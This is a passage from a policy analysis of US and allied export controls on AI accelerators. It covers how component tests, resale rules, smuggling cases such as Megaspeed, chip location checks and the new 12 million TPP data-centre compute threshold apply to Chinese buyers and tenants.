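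Governments also differ over whom they check. American controls on advanced chips take into account the buyer's parent company, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms. The other four governments mainly license listed goods by destination, with extra rules for military uses and named companies. A Finnish exporter would therefore usually treat a Chinese-owned data centre in Malaysia as a Malaysian customer.

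American rules are sometimes looser than the EU's. An EU company normally needs a licence to send a 4A003.g switch to Malaysia, because the EU's general authorisation for close allies does not cover Malaysia. An American company can often make the same sale under the GBS licence exception. A buyer building a cluster could order each part from whichever country's rules make it easiest to get.

Allied governments could agree on a common list. Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China's Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Industries* (2022) judged that the first American chip controls would depend heavily on whether the EU, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan adopted similar ones. Japan and the Netherlands set a precedent in 2023 by introducing restrictions on chip-making equipment. Mondaq described part of BIS's revision that October as an apparent attempt to match them.

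For accelerators and HBM, the foreign direct product rule already covers much of the gap. Alignment would still give local officials a reason to inspect shipments and prosecute violations, and it would reduce resentment of American rules that apply to goods made abroad. In the November rule, BIS takes a harsher approach, threatening countries that tolerate evasion with consequences that include import restrictions and a lower status in the US export control system. This may get results faster than negotiation, but governments that resent the threat could become less willing to share information about buyers.

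Alignment would achieve less for networking, since China can supply its own transceivers and switches.

### A cluster with two kinds of accelerator

Chinese government policy makes mixed clusters more likely. Tang and Tran cite reports that Beijing has sometimes approved imports of foreign chips on condition that the buyer also buy a minimum amount of Chinese ones, under a "70:30" ratio. A buyer that meets this condition may end up with both kinds in the same building.

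Suppose a company in Shenzhen has 500 H200s and 500 Ascend 910Cs, connected by Finnish switches. The H200s have a combined TPP of about 7.9 million and the Ascends about 6.2 million, for a total of about 14.2 million. At hypothetical prices, the H200s cost $15 million, the Ascends $10 million, and the switches and other foreign equipment another $10 million. BIS would not classify the whole cluster as one product, but a regulator that did would get a different answer from each form of component test.

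| Form of test | What it would control |
|---|---|
| Performance threshold | All 1,000 accelerators, but not the switches |
| Containment | The whole cluster, including the switches |
| Value share, 25 per cent limit | The whole cluster if the H200s are US-made, or nothing if they are Taiwan-made |
| Function, narrow reading | Only the switches |
| Function, broad reading | Almost everything |

Both chips exceed the performance threshold of 4,800 TPP, so they get the same result. The regulator may not be able to act on that result for the Ascends, since they may never leave China. Under containment, a single H200 would bring the other 999 accelerators and every switch into scope.

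The American share of the cluster's value is 43 per cent if the H200s count as American and zero if they don't. The company could reduce the share from 43 to 25 per cent by buying 1,250 more Ascends, which would also make the cluster more powerful.

The function test gives the strangest result. Without the H200s, the Ascends could continue the training run at about 44 per cent of the original speed, and without the Ascends, the H200s could continue at about 56 per cent. Neither group is necessary, but the cluster cannot train one model without the switches. On the narrow reading, the only essential components are therefore the Finnish switches, which do no arithmetic for the model. If the regulator instead counts the cluster's full speed as its proper performance, nearly everything becomes essential, as it did for a single rack.

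### Whose chips trained the model?

If credit were divided by peak speed, the American H200s would account for 56 per cent of the training. But chips rarely run at peak speed, and if the H200s averaged 40 per cent of theirs and the Ascends 25 per cent, the American share would be 67 per cent. The operator could calculate this share from its logs, but an exporter or an inspector looking at the hardware could not.

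Many operators would not use Nvidia H200s and Huawei Ascends in the same training run. The two use different software, and in ordinary synchronised training the faster chips wait for the slower ones unless engineers give the faster ones more of the work. It would be simpler to run experiments on the Ascends and the final training on the H200s, or the reverse. At many AI companies, experiments use much more compute than the final run, so it would be reasonable to say that either group of chips produced the model.

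If a company first trains a model on licensed H200s and then improves it on Ascends, it is unclear how the January 2026 policy's restriction on sharing model weights applies. On one reading, the restriction covers any model that used the H200s at some stage. Following that reading would be safer for the buyer, but BIS would need access to training records to enforce it.

Outside China, whether the November rule applies can depend on whether a data centre's Ascend chips count towards its aggregate TPP. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains that an operator calculates this total by adding the values of the "specified" chips or commodities in the relevant group. If a data centre in Mexico rented the same 1,000 accelerators to Chinese companies, the total would be 14.2 million TPP with the Ascends and 7.9 million without them. The threshold is 12 million, so this control would apply only if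 the Ascends count.

Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department Of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025) describes guidance in which BIS presumes that anyone who uses, sells, finances or services an Ascend 910B, 910C or 910D is violating the EAR, unless BIS authorised the chip. BIS presumes this because a company needed permission for an earlier step, such as production, and did not get it. This suggests that an operator in Mexico would have a legal problem with the Ascends before it had to work out how to add up the TPP.

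The Ascends could also affect a second control. Holland & Knight reports that BIS now interprets its 2023 rule to cover a data centre where a Chinese company remotely uses more than 50 per cent of the total compute. A Chinese tenant with 400 of the Mexican site's 500 H200s would have 80 per cent of the American compute but only 45 per cent of the total. If BIS counts the Ascends, adding Chinese chips for other customers could take the tenant below the limit without reducing its access to American chips.

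One response is that regulators don't need to know which chips trained the model, because an H200 bound for China needs a licence whatever other chips the buyer uses with it. Refusing the licence removes 56 per cent of the cluster's peak speed, so a 60-day run would take about 136 days on the Ascends alone.

This argument is persuasive for deciding whether to approve an export, and it avoids disputes about Finnish switches. It is less helpful once BIS has approved the chips, because the January policy's restriction on sharing weights applies to what the buyer does with them. BIS could make that restriction easier to apply by requiring the buyer to keep licensed H200s in a separate cluster with its own logs. The buyer could then no longer combine them with its Ascends, and BIS would still need a way to inspect the logs in China.

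## Where do component tests fail when hardware is resold?

An H200 has the same TPP and classification whether Nvidia or its third owner sells it. Resale changes the owner, the location and often the use, which usually decide whether a sale needs a licence. The first seller may never learn about later sales.

Suppose a German distributor buys 100 H200s and sells them to a company in the Philippines, which sells them to a reseller in Hong Kong. If none of the earlier buyers has a Chinese parent, only the last sale needs a licence, because BIS treats Hong Kong as part of China. A test of the chips can't identify that sale, because it gives the same result at every stage. If the Philippine company sells without a licence, it breaks US law, but BIS can act only if it finds out about the sale. The German distributor has probably done nothing wrong unless it had reason to suspect where the chips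 were going.

### What the law asks of later owners

BIS's authority over hardware continues after resale, so later owners may also need licences. According to BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), nobody may proceed with a transaction knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. A company that learns its second-hand accelerators were smuggled could therefore break the law by reselling them.

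Much depends on what a seller knows. The EAR's "high probability" standard of knowledge dates from 1996. A post on NYU's compliance and enforcement blog compares it with the US law against foreign bribery, which has used the same standard since 1988 to deal with companies that pay bribes through agents. Both standards are meant to stop companies from using middlemen to avoid learning the facts.

Under BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, a seller who sees no "red flags" can usually rely on what the customer says and has no general duty to investigate. A seller who does see one must make inquiries. If these don't explain it, the seller must abandon the sale or take the matter to BIS. Companies may not tell their sales staff to avoid the subject, and what one employee knows can count against the whole firm.

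Some red flags are decades old, such as a customer who offers cash for a very expensive item or names a freight company as the final destination. In May 2025 BIS added 11 for advanced chips, including a customer that had never received such chips before October 2022, a large order going to a home address, and an end user whose registered office is a law firm or a virtual office. BIS also suggested asking buyers whether they will use, stock or resell the chips, and to whom they would resell them. It recommended that buyers promise to pass the EAR's requirements on to their own customers.

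These suggestions are only best practice, but a binding duty has also applied since November 2026. According to National Law Review, a supplier who ships without a licence must tell the recipient that a later change to a restricted data-centre use will need BIS's permission.

The red flags are best at exposing shell companies. A reseller with a real office and a real data centre would trigger few of them. Each seller also mainly questions its own customer, so if that customer lies convincingly, the seller may have met its obligations even though the chips end up in China.

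### How many chips have been diverted?

The best-known estimate, published in June 2025 by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, is that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The range is wide because the estimate relies largely on press reports of individual deals.

The 90-day training run in the earlier example would take about 186,000 H200s. If one developer had 140,000 chips of the same speed, the high end of that range, it could finish the run in about 120 days. With 10,000, the low end, it would need more than four and a half years. The smuggled chips went to many buyers, so neither figure describes an actual cluster.

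The Financial Times instead examined sales contracts and company filings and interviewed people involved in the trade. It reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. At $30,000 each, the price in the earlier server example, that would be about 33,000 chips, or about 17,000 if Chinese buyers paid twice as much. At those rates, between 67,000 and 133,000 chips would reach China in a year, which is broadly consistent with the think tank's median, though for a different period.

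According to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its 'no sell'*, US officials have charged 17 people in six investigations under the Trump administration over alleged smuggling of chips worth billions of dollars. These figures cover only suspects the government found, and they can include shipments that officials stopped.

In June 2026 a source told the South China Morning Post that Chinese companies had probably bought hundreds of thousands of servers or chips through foreign subsidiaries, according to Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China*. Many of these may still be in South-East Asia, so adding them to the smuggling estimates would be a mistake.

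### Three cases

In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that Hao Global, a company in Texas, and its owner had pleaded guilty to smuggling. Over about seven months they had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. The company bought the chips inside the United States, where a sale between two American firms normally needs no export licence. BIS therefore could not have applied a component test until the chips reached the border, and by then the smugglers had falsified the paperwork to hide what the chips were and where they were going.

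Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025, accusing them of misleading suppliers about who would use a set of servers. A government minister said the servers were worth about $390 million and probably contained Nvidia chips. The servers went from Singapore to Malaysia, and the minister said it was unclear whether they had stayed there. The charges are about lying to the suppliers because Singapore does not enforce American licence requirements as its own law.

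The third case, Megaspeed, is the largest and the least settled. Shilov, in *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, describes it as a Singapore cloud company founded in 2023 as the overseas unit of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud business. It bought about $2 billion of Nvidia hardware in roughly a year, and later reports put its deals far higher. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, gives a total of $12 billion.

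A US official visited Megaspeed's Malaysian data centre in September 2024 and found some chips still in their boxes. 聯合新聞網's *禁售的輝達AI晶片是否流向中國？*, a Taiwanese summary of a New York Times investigation, says officials suspected the chips might go on to China but had no conclusive evidence. In November 2026 the Commerce and Justice Departments confirmed a criminal investigation. According to their joint statement, Commerce asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list the next month, and US agents and Singapore officials then inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive.

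Shipments may have continued for another eight months. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* relays a New York Times report that a Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, kept receiving large quantities of Nvidia chips during that time. Nvidia has argued that it had the Commerce Department's permission.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the joint statement does not announce charges against it. Nvidia said in December 2025 that its own review had found no diversion, and that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders and operated entirely outside China (UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China*). According to the same article, Megaspeed's largest customer is the Chinese technology group Alibaba. If Alibaba only rents computing power in Malaysia, there may have been no smuggling, and until November 2026 the rental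 was much harder for BIS to control.

Some of BIS's 2025 red flags would have applied to Megaspeed. It was a new company with no purchases before October 2022, and the New York Times found its Singapore office almost empty. But BIS published the flags after Megaspeed had made much of its reported $2 billion in purchases. A seller who checked only the company's headquarters and shareholders might have found no reason to stop the sale.

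### Chinese companies' foreign affiliates

A Chinese company can obtain chips without smuggling if its subsidiary in Malaysia can buy them directly. BIS introduced a licence requirement for sales to such subsidiaries on 17 November 2023. In January 2025 it moved the part covering the fastest chips into the AI Diffusion Rule. When BIS chose not to enforce that rule, some exporters asked whether the older requirement had lapsed too.

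On 31 May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security said that exporters had needed a licence throughout, because the requirement was older than the Diffusion Rule. It also said that, "until further notice", the guidance did not require genuine data-centre operators to stop using or servicing their chips. Without that assurance, a strict reading could have forced operators to switch off equipment they had bought in good faith. But the assurance also let some Chinese-owned sites keep running chips that a supplier should not have sold them.

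Under the 2023 version of the rule, a seller was in violation only if it had "knowledge" of the buyer's Chinese parent. According to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*, the 2025 version applied strict liability, so an honest mistake about the parent could still be a violation. This was harsher for resellers, who may know little about their customers' owners.

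The requirement may have changed again, since Holland & Knight describes the version in force after November 2026 under its original section of the EAR, where knowledge is a condition. But BIS wrote that the control had always covered chips bought "directly or indirectly" for a Chinese company, so a purchase through an independent middleman is covered if the seller knows whom the middleman is buying for.

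### Licences by destination

BIS now relies less on the seller's judgement when the fastest chips are sold in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. In November 2026 it introduced a licence requirement for shipments to or within each of these countries, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains. A company that imports an H200 into Malaysia therefore needs a licence, and so does a Malaysian company that resells it to another company there. This lets BIS examine the buyer before the sale, without having to prove afterwards what the seller knew.

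Megaspeed operated in three of the five countries. Those three were also outside the October 2023 extension of licence requirements to 43 countries, which probably made them more attractive to buyers looking for another route. The same could now happen in other countries, such as the Philippines or Mexico. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser, but the government would have to notice the new route first.

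The exemption for US-headquartered buyers spares American cloud companies, which are building large sites in the region and have much to lose from a violation. But an American buyer can still be dishonest, as Hao Global was. Suppliers' mandatory monthly reports will help BIS compare what they say they shipped with what it finds on site, but a report arrives after the sale, and a chip can leave the country in the meantime. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that the exemption does not displace other controls, so a US-owned site in Malaysia still needs a licence to pass the chips to a Chinese-owned company.

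A destination rule also requires the seller to know where the goods are going. Nvidia told investors that customers billed in Singapore accounted for 18 per cent of its revenue in its 2025 financial year, while shipments to Singapore accounted for less than 2 per cent. Many companies place orders through Singapore for goods that go elsewhere, so an invoice address does not reliably show whether the new requirement applies.

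### The United Arab Emirates

Law firms disagree about whether the November rule covers the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Holland & Knight lists a new licence requirement for the UAE, separate from the one for the five countries. A&O Shearman and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer mention only the five countries.

A rule that BIS published in July 2026, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), probably explains why the law firms disagree. BIS moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, which consists mostly of close US allies, but kept the licence requirement for advanced chips. For the fastest chips, that requirement still depended on the Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement, which BIS was enforcing only for certain destinations. When BIS deleted the worldwide requirement in November, it needed a separate provision to keep the UAE covered. If so,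 Holland & Knight is right that the text is new, and the other firms are right to treat the five countries as the real change.

Approved recipients in the UAE need no licence. They include government agencies, the Emirati AI companies G42 and Core42, and eight American companies with their subsidiaries, among them Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. The approvals for G42 and Core42 expire on 6 April 2027 unless BIS acts, and BIS expects the two to become US companies by then or apply again. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE*, BIS has to approve each recipient by name, so press reports that the UAE could now buy AI hardware licence-free were wrong.

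This approach handles resale better than a country-wide rule in one respect, because an approved company cannot sell its chips to an unlisted neighbour without a licence. The exemption requires the final recipient and every end user to be on the list. However, the approach depends heavily on which companies BIS chooses. Approval does not override the end-use controls, so G42 could still need a licence to rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese customers.

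### Used and refurbished hardware

BIS applies the same AI chip limits to used and new hardware. A five-year-old accelerator that reaches the limits in 3A090 is still controlled, even if its owner has replaced it with something several times faster. As the largest operators upgrade, more of these chips will probably reach the second-hand market, where sellers are smaller and less likely to employ export lawyers.

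There appear to be no reliable figures for this trade, and the best evidence comes from repairs. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small companies in Shenzhen were repairing Nvidia accelerators that the United States had banned from sale to China, and that one was handling up to 500 a month. Nvidia has argued that smuggled chips make a poor basis for a data centre because it supports only authorised products. Buyers can apparently get some of that support from repair shops, although fixing a single card is much easier than keeping a large cluster running.

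BIS's general red flags cover some of these situations. One applies when a seller is asked to service or upgrade an item and does not know whether an earlier owner obtained a required licence. Another applies when someone has altered an item after export for a more advanced use. A small dealer would find these red flags hard to follow, because sellers do not have to pass on a chip's licence history.

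Falling prices as hardware ages can also change the result of a value-share test. Suppose a foreign company builds eight US-made H100s into a server with $190,000 of foreign parts. If the H100s were new and cost $240,000 in total, they would make up 56 per cent of the server's value. If they were used and cost $60,000 in total, they would make up 24 per cent, just under the 25 per cent limit for China, though the server would have the same computing power. Taiwan-made H100s would remain under the EAR through the direct product rule, so for now the lower resale price affects the status of only a minority of chips.

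### Can a chip show where it is?

The most discussed remedy is a location check built into the chip or its software. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 kilometres a second, so the chip can be at most 100 kilometres from the server for each millisecond the round trip takes.

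A data centre in Kuala Lumpur is about 300 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply to a server in Singapore could take as little as 3 milliseconds. If the reply takes 6 milliseconds, the chip is within 600 kilometres, or within 900 if some of the signal travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there could not reply that quickly. A slow reply is harder to interpret, because the chip could be distant or the network congested.

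Location verification is cheap and does not reveal what the chip is computing. It cannot check a chip that is offline, and it would not have settled the suspicion that Megaspeed served Chinese customers remotely from Malaysia, since those chips would have been where they were supposed to be. It also fails if the owner can extract the chip's key. Ansari argues that governance hardware need not be tamper-proof if inspectors can see the tampering afterwards, as with the seals nuclear inspectors use.

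Nvidia has opposed building "kill switches" and back doors into its chips, saying they would create security holes for hackers. A location check does not have to switch anything off, but foreign buyers may distrust it too. In July 2025, after American lawmakers had called for chips to be tracked, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20 chip. That December, Reuters reported that Nvidia had built optional software that could estimate a chip's location. The software helps honest data centres find missing hardware, but a smuggler would not install it.

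Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in both chambers in May 2025. It would make BIS require location checks on controlled chips and oblige exporters to report evidence of diversion. Congress does not appear to have enacted it by the start of December 2026, and the bill will lapse if it has not become law by 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends. BIS did not include a location requirement in its November rule.

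### Registries and inspections

A registry would record each accelerator's serial number, owner and site, and owners would have to report every sale. Because few companies make accelerators, the first sale would be fairly easy to record. Later sales would be harder to record, because the sellers most likely to leave a sale unreported are those selling to forbidden buyers.

A registry has become more useful since January 2026, when BIS began considering licences to sell H200s to China. An H200 in Shenzhen may now be there legally, so its model number no longer shows that someone smuggled it. An investigator also needs its serial number and a record of which chips BIS licensed. Malaysia is moving in a similar direction. Its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access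 to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Owners may object that such records would reveal their computing power to competitors and foreign governments.

Inspectors could use a registry to check a large site without counting every chip. If 10 per cent of the listed chips are missing and an inspector looks for 50 serial numbers chosen at random, the chance of finding all 50 is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent. If only 1 per cent are missing, the inspector would have to look for 300 to reduce the chance of finding them all to about 5 per cent. The check works only if the operator does not know in advance which chips the inspector will choose.

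BIS has had too few people to carry out inspections often. The Center for a New American Security found that a single export control officer was responsible for South-East Asia and Australasia. Private auditors could do some of the work, and BIS already recommends that suppliers visit data centres or hire independent auditors. But suppliers would then be paying for audits that could lead them to cancel their own sales. Inspectors also need the host government's consent, which is much easier to get in Singapore than in China.

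An inspection shows only what was on the site that day. The official who found the boxed chips in Malaysia could confirm that they had arrived, but not whether they would stay. Location checks could cover the time between inspections, and inspectors could find out why a chip had stopped responding, so using both would work better than using either alone.

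## Does counting a data centre's total compute work better?

Neither component tests nor location checks can identify the people who use a data centre's chips remotely. Since 19 November 2026, BIS has also based the licence requirement, under section 744.24 of the EAR, on how much of a data centre's compute goes to companies from embargoed countries.

A seller needs a licence to send advanced chips or servers to a data centre outside the United States if the seller knows the site provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to or for restricted companies. These are companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or Country Group D:5. BIS reviews applications case by case. According to National Law Review, sellers cannot use licence exceptions unless BIS specifically allows them, and BIS can notify a company that particular shipments need a licence.

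The threshold applies to the computing power that restricted companies can access, whatever the size of the site. A Norwegian data centre with 20,000 H100s could rent 700 of them to a Chinese company and stay below the threshold, at 11.1 million TPP. Renting out 800 would exceed it, at 12.7 million. Read literally, the control would then apply to every new shipment to the site, even eight H100s for a Norwegian university, because those chips would also be going to a data centre that gives a restricted company access above the threshold.

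### Linked sites, new tenants and old contracts

BIS adds up the computing power that restricted companies can access across "linked data centers". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer describes these as facilities whose physical or digital connections let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data. If one operator has linked sites in Frankfurt and Milan and rents 400 H100s at each to the same Chinese company, the company gets 6.3 million TPP from each site and 12.7 million in total.

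Cloud companies routinely balance work between sites, so many of their data centres probably count as linked. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the compute that serves restricted customers from the rest. But an operator could cut the links between two sites and leave the customer to connect them over the internet, and it is unclear whether the sites would still count as linked.

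Because BIS treats a new end use as a transfer, an operator can need a licence long after the chips arrive. It would need one if a Chinese tenant expanded from 700 H100s to 800, and probably could if a Chinese group bought an Irish games company that already rented 1,000 H100s, even with no change in the data centre. WilmerHale notes that the requirement covers operators who had no part in importing the hardware, and that BIS made no exception for foreign sites run by American companies.

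The customer checks that suppliers must obtain from a data centre have to cover ownership and control. BIS says this is meant to stop companies avoiding the rules through "corporate restructurings or spinoffs". Holland & Knight reads the requirement as broader than the usual question of who the ultimate parent is. A Singapore company with no Chinese parent could still need a closer look if one person in China controls its board.

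BIS exempts compute that customers use only for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products, services or content. For example, an online shop in Shanghai could rent 5,000 H100s in Germany to choose which shoes to show each visitor. The supplier must report the customer, the aggregate TPP and the checks it made, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The shop would lose the exemption if it also used the system to write product descriptions, because systems that generate new content do not qualify.

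The exemption brings back a problem that counting compute was supposed to reduce. The total is the same whether the tenant is recommending products or training a language model, so the operator has to examine the work or trust the tenant. Katten also found that BIS's text is inconsistent, since one passage exempts recommender systems while another seems to let operators serve them for only 90 days without a licence.

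The 90 days come from the transition for existing customers. A data centre that was already providing a "significant volume" of compute to restricted companies has until 17 February 2027 to get a licence if it wants to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer stresses that applying by then is not enough, so an operator could miss the deadline if BIS is slow to decide. BIS did not define "significant volume" here. WilmerHale infers that it probably means the 12 million threshold, but notes that BIS did not identify which prohibition such a licence would lift.

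### How much computing power is 12 million TPP?

BIS did not translate the threshold into hardware, but National Law Review (2026) made these estimates:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB200 rack | 2,592,000 | 5 |
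| Nvidia GB300 rack | 3,888,000 | 4 |

The rack figures are rounded up, since four GB200 racks come to about 10.4 million TPP. Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's training cost implies that an H100 rents for about $2 an hour. At that price, renting 758 H100s would cost about $13 million a year, a substantial but not unusual contract for a technology company.

The threshold is far below frontier scale. With the earlier example's assumptions of 5 × 10²⁶ operations and 35 per cent of peak speed, the calculation for 758 H100s is:

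- Peak 16-bit speed: 758 × 989.5 trillion ≈ 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second
- Speed at 35 per cent of peak: ≈ 2.6 × 10¹⁷ operations a second
- Time needed: 5 × 10²⁶ ÷ 2.6 × 10¹⁷ ≈ 1.9 × 10⁹ seconds, or about 60 years

Using other chips would make little difference, because TPP is proportional to peak speed. The 82,000 Blackwells that could finish the run in 90 days have a combined TPP of about 3 billion, roughly 250 times the threshold.

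BIS may have good reasons for choosing such a low number. It says it wants to prevent access to enough compute for "training or running" advanced models, so frontier training is only part of its concern. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which have the same arithmetic speed as H100s. Together, the chips had a TPP of about 32 million. A tenant just below the threshold could repeat that run in about five months if it used its chips as efficiently.

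Running a trained model takes much less hardware than training it. A model with 500 billion weights, stored at one byte each, fills 500 gigabytes. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of HBM, so each of the 95 servers needed to reach the threshold could hold a complete copy. A tenant could use them to offer the model to customers, generate training data for another model or run many automated agents at once.

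A low threshold also covers a lot of ordinary business. A Chinese car maker that rents five GB200 racks in Germany to simulate crashes would exceed the threshold, even though it has no plans to train a frontier model. BIS could approve the licence, but the car maker would have to wait for a decision, and its cloud provider might turn it away instead.

The threshold is also less than half the 26.9 million TPP that a customer could have received each year without a licence under the AI Diffusion Rule. WilmerHale cites this comparison to argue that the new threshold is notably low, but the two numbers measure different things. The older one limited chip deliveries to each final recipient. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), sellers could make any number of shipments as long as the yearly total stayed below the limit. A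 recipient could therefore have built up about 5,100 H100s over three years, with a total TPP of 80.7 million.

The new threshold limits restricted companies' access at any one time, and it does not grow from year to year. But it does not limit other customers. A German research institute can now buy 50,000 H100s for its own use without a BIS licence, whereas under the Diffusion Rule a purchase of that size would have depended on Germany's special status as an ally.

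A fixed threshold will also cover smaller installations as hardware improves. A tenant needed 758 of Nvidia's 2022 accelerators to exceed it but needs only 223 B300s. If BIS leaves the threshold unchanged, a future tenant might exceed it with a single rack. If frontier training runs keep growing, the threshold will also be an even smaller fraction of the computing power they use.

### Which chips count?

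Counting total compute works better than testing individual sales when a data centre buys from several suppliers. In the earlier example of a German site supplied by two resellers, neither order reached the threshold, but the operator can add the two together. It makes no difference whether the chips are new or used, or how many owners they have had.

It is less clear which chips to add. BIS adds up "specified" items, which WilmerHale describes as the "advanced chips and listed equipment" in a group. This description suggests that uncontrolled chips do not count. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS similarly counted only chips that "meet or exceed the scope of ECCN 3A090.a" when it limited how much of a cloud company's fleet could be in certain countries. An operator would presumably not count a server and the chips inside it separately, since that would double the total.

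If the total included only chips that meet the limits in 3A090, a data centre could rent 20,000 H20s to a Chinese company without coming under section 744.24. Those chips total about 47 million TPP, nearly four times the threshold, but each H20 is just below the 3A090 limits. The rule is meant to cover the whole data centre, but it would have the same weakness as a limit on each chip. Counting every chip would close this gap, but operators would have to include host processors and old gaming cards, which would add work and very little accuracy. BIS could instead count any data-centre accelerator above a much lower TPP.

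Chinese accelerators probably count toward the total. ECCN 3A090 describes chips by their speed and density, not by where they were designed, and an Ascend 910C is well above the 4,800 TPP limit. On that reading, the earlier Mexican site with both H200s and Ascends would exceed the threshold, but it would stay below if "specified" means only items subject to the EAR. BIS has not settled the question and could do so with one sentence in the final rule.

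Counting the Ascends makes sense if the aim is to measure what a tenant can do. It would also discourage operators from combining Chinese and American chips for the same restricted customer. But it would make BIS's 50 per cent test easier to avoid, as the Mexican example showed. BIS may therefore need a different way of counting for each control.

Counting total compute would have helped most in a case like Megaspeed. If all of its reported $2 billion of Nvidia hardware had been eight-H100 servers at $300,000 each, it would have had about 53,000 accelerators with a total of 844 million TPP, 70 times the threshold. Renting only 1.5 per cent of that capacity to Alibaba, reportedly its largest customer, would have required a licence under today's rule. BIS would not have needed to show that any chip had left Malaysia. But chips diverted to China would no longer have counted towards the data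 centre's total, so this approach cannot replace checks on diversion.

### Who can measure access, and how could tenants split it?

The operator is best placed to count a data centre's total compute. A cloud company already knows which accelerators it has and bills customers for using them. A supplier usually knows only its own sales and what the operator tells it, while BIS sees licence applications, reports and whatever its inspectors find. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects the calculation to be technically difficult and advises companies to document their method, which seems sensible when several methods are defensible.

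TPP is a speed, so a TPP threshold does not measure how much work a tenant does. A company that rents 1,500 H100s for one day has access to 23.7 million TPP and exceeds the threshold, while one that rents 757 for ten years stays below it and gets about 1,800 times as many chip-hours. A limit on total operations, or on chip-hours, would be closer to what training requires. But a tenant could do a lot of work before reaching that limit, and the operator might learn only afterwards that it needed a licence.

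It is also unclear whether operators should combine the compute of different tenants. Suppose 20 unrelated Chinese companies each rent 50 H100s from a site in Spain. Each has access to 0.8 million TPP, but together they have 15.8 million. BIS's preamble refers to compute for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in another, which supports either reading. Katten advises operators to track each customer group against the threshold, while Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks BIS left the question open and operators will need to measure access across their entire customer base.

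Adding together the compute used by all restricted customers would be harder to avoid, because a developer could otherwise rent through several companies that appear unrelated. The ownership checks should reveal subsidiaries of one parent, but would be less likely to expose a friend's company or a broker. Katten lists opaque resellers and brokers among the main risks for that reason. However, the rule could also require 20 unrelated small businesses to get a licence because they chose the same cloud provider.

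Neither method would stop a tenant from splitting its work between unlinked operators. A developer could rent 750 H100s from each of 100 operators, 75,000 in total, and every operator would correctly find that it was below the threshold. On the earlier assumptions, those chips could do the work of the example training run in a little over seven months. Coordinating them over the internet would be much harder, and the public low-communication runs have been thousands of times smaller than the example run. But a developer could easily divide up experiments, data generation and customer requests, because the sites would not need to work together.

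Only the tenant would know the full total. A regulator could find it only if operators reported their large restricted customers, including those below the threshold, to one place. BIS could then add up the compute they report by ultimate parent. Operators might object to giving the US government their customer lists, and some countries' privacy laws could prevent it.

Indirect access is a harder problem, because the control covers non-Chinese customers that only provide models to a restricted company, as well as those that train models for it. Suppose a French developer trains a model on 5,000 H100s in Norway and sells access to it in several countries, including to one company in China. The developer used 79 million TPP, but the Chinese customer may account for a tiny share of its business. If the whole cluster counts as compute "for" that customer, one sale could trigger the control. If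 only the customer's share counts, someone has to decide how to calculate it. BIS's wording gives reason for concern about the sale but does not specify how to count the compute.

### The older control on chips "for an entity"

BIS also says its November 2023 licence requirement, in section 744.23(a)(3) of the EAR, already covered some remote access. The text refers to advanced chips "for an entity" with a restricted headquarters or parent, and most companies understood this to mean chips that such an entity would receive.

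BIS states in the November rule that the requirement was never limited in this way. According to Holland & Knight, BIS reads "for" to include purchases on a restricted company's behalf and sites where such a company is the only or main remote user, meaning it uses more than 50 per cent of the total compute. This test has no minimum size, so it can cover sites below the 12 million threshold. The table assumes that the seller knew about the tenant when it shipped the chips and that the site contains only H100s.

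| H100s at the site | H100s used by one Chinese tenant | Over 50 per cent? | Over 12 million TPP? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 | Yes | No |
| 1,000 | 700 | Yes | No |
| 1,600 | 790 | No | Yes |
| 2,000 | 1,500 | Yes | Yes |
| 100,000 | 700 | No | No |

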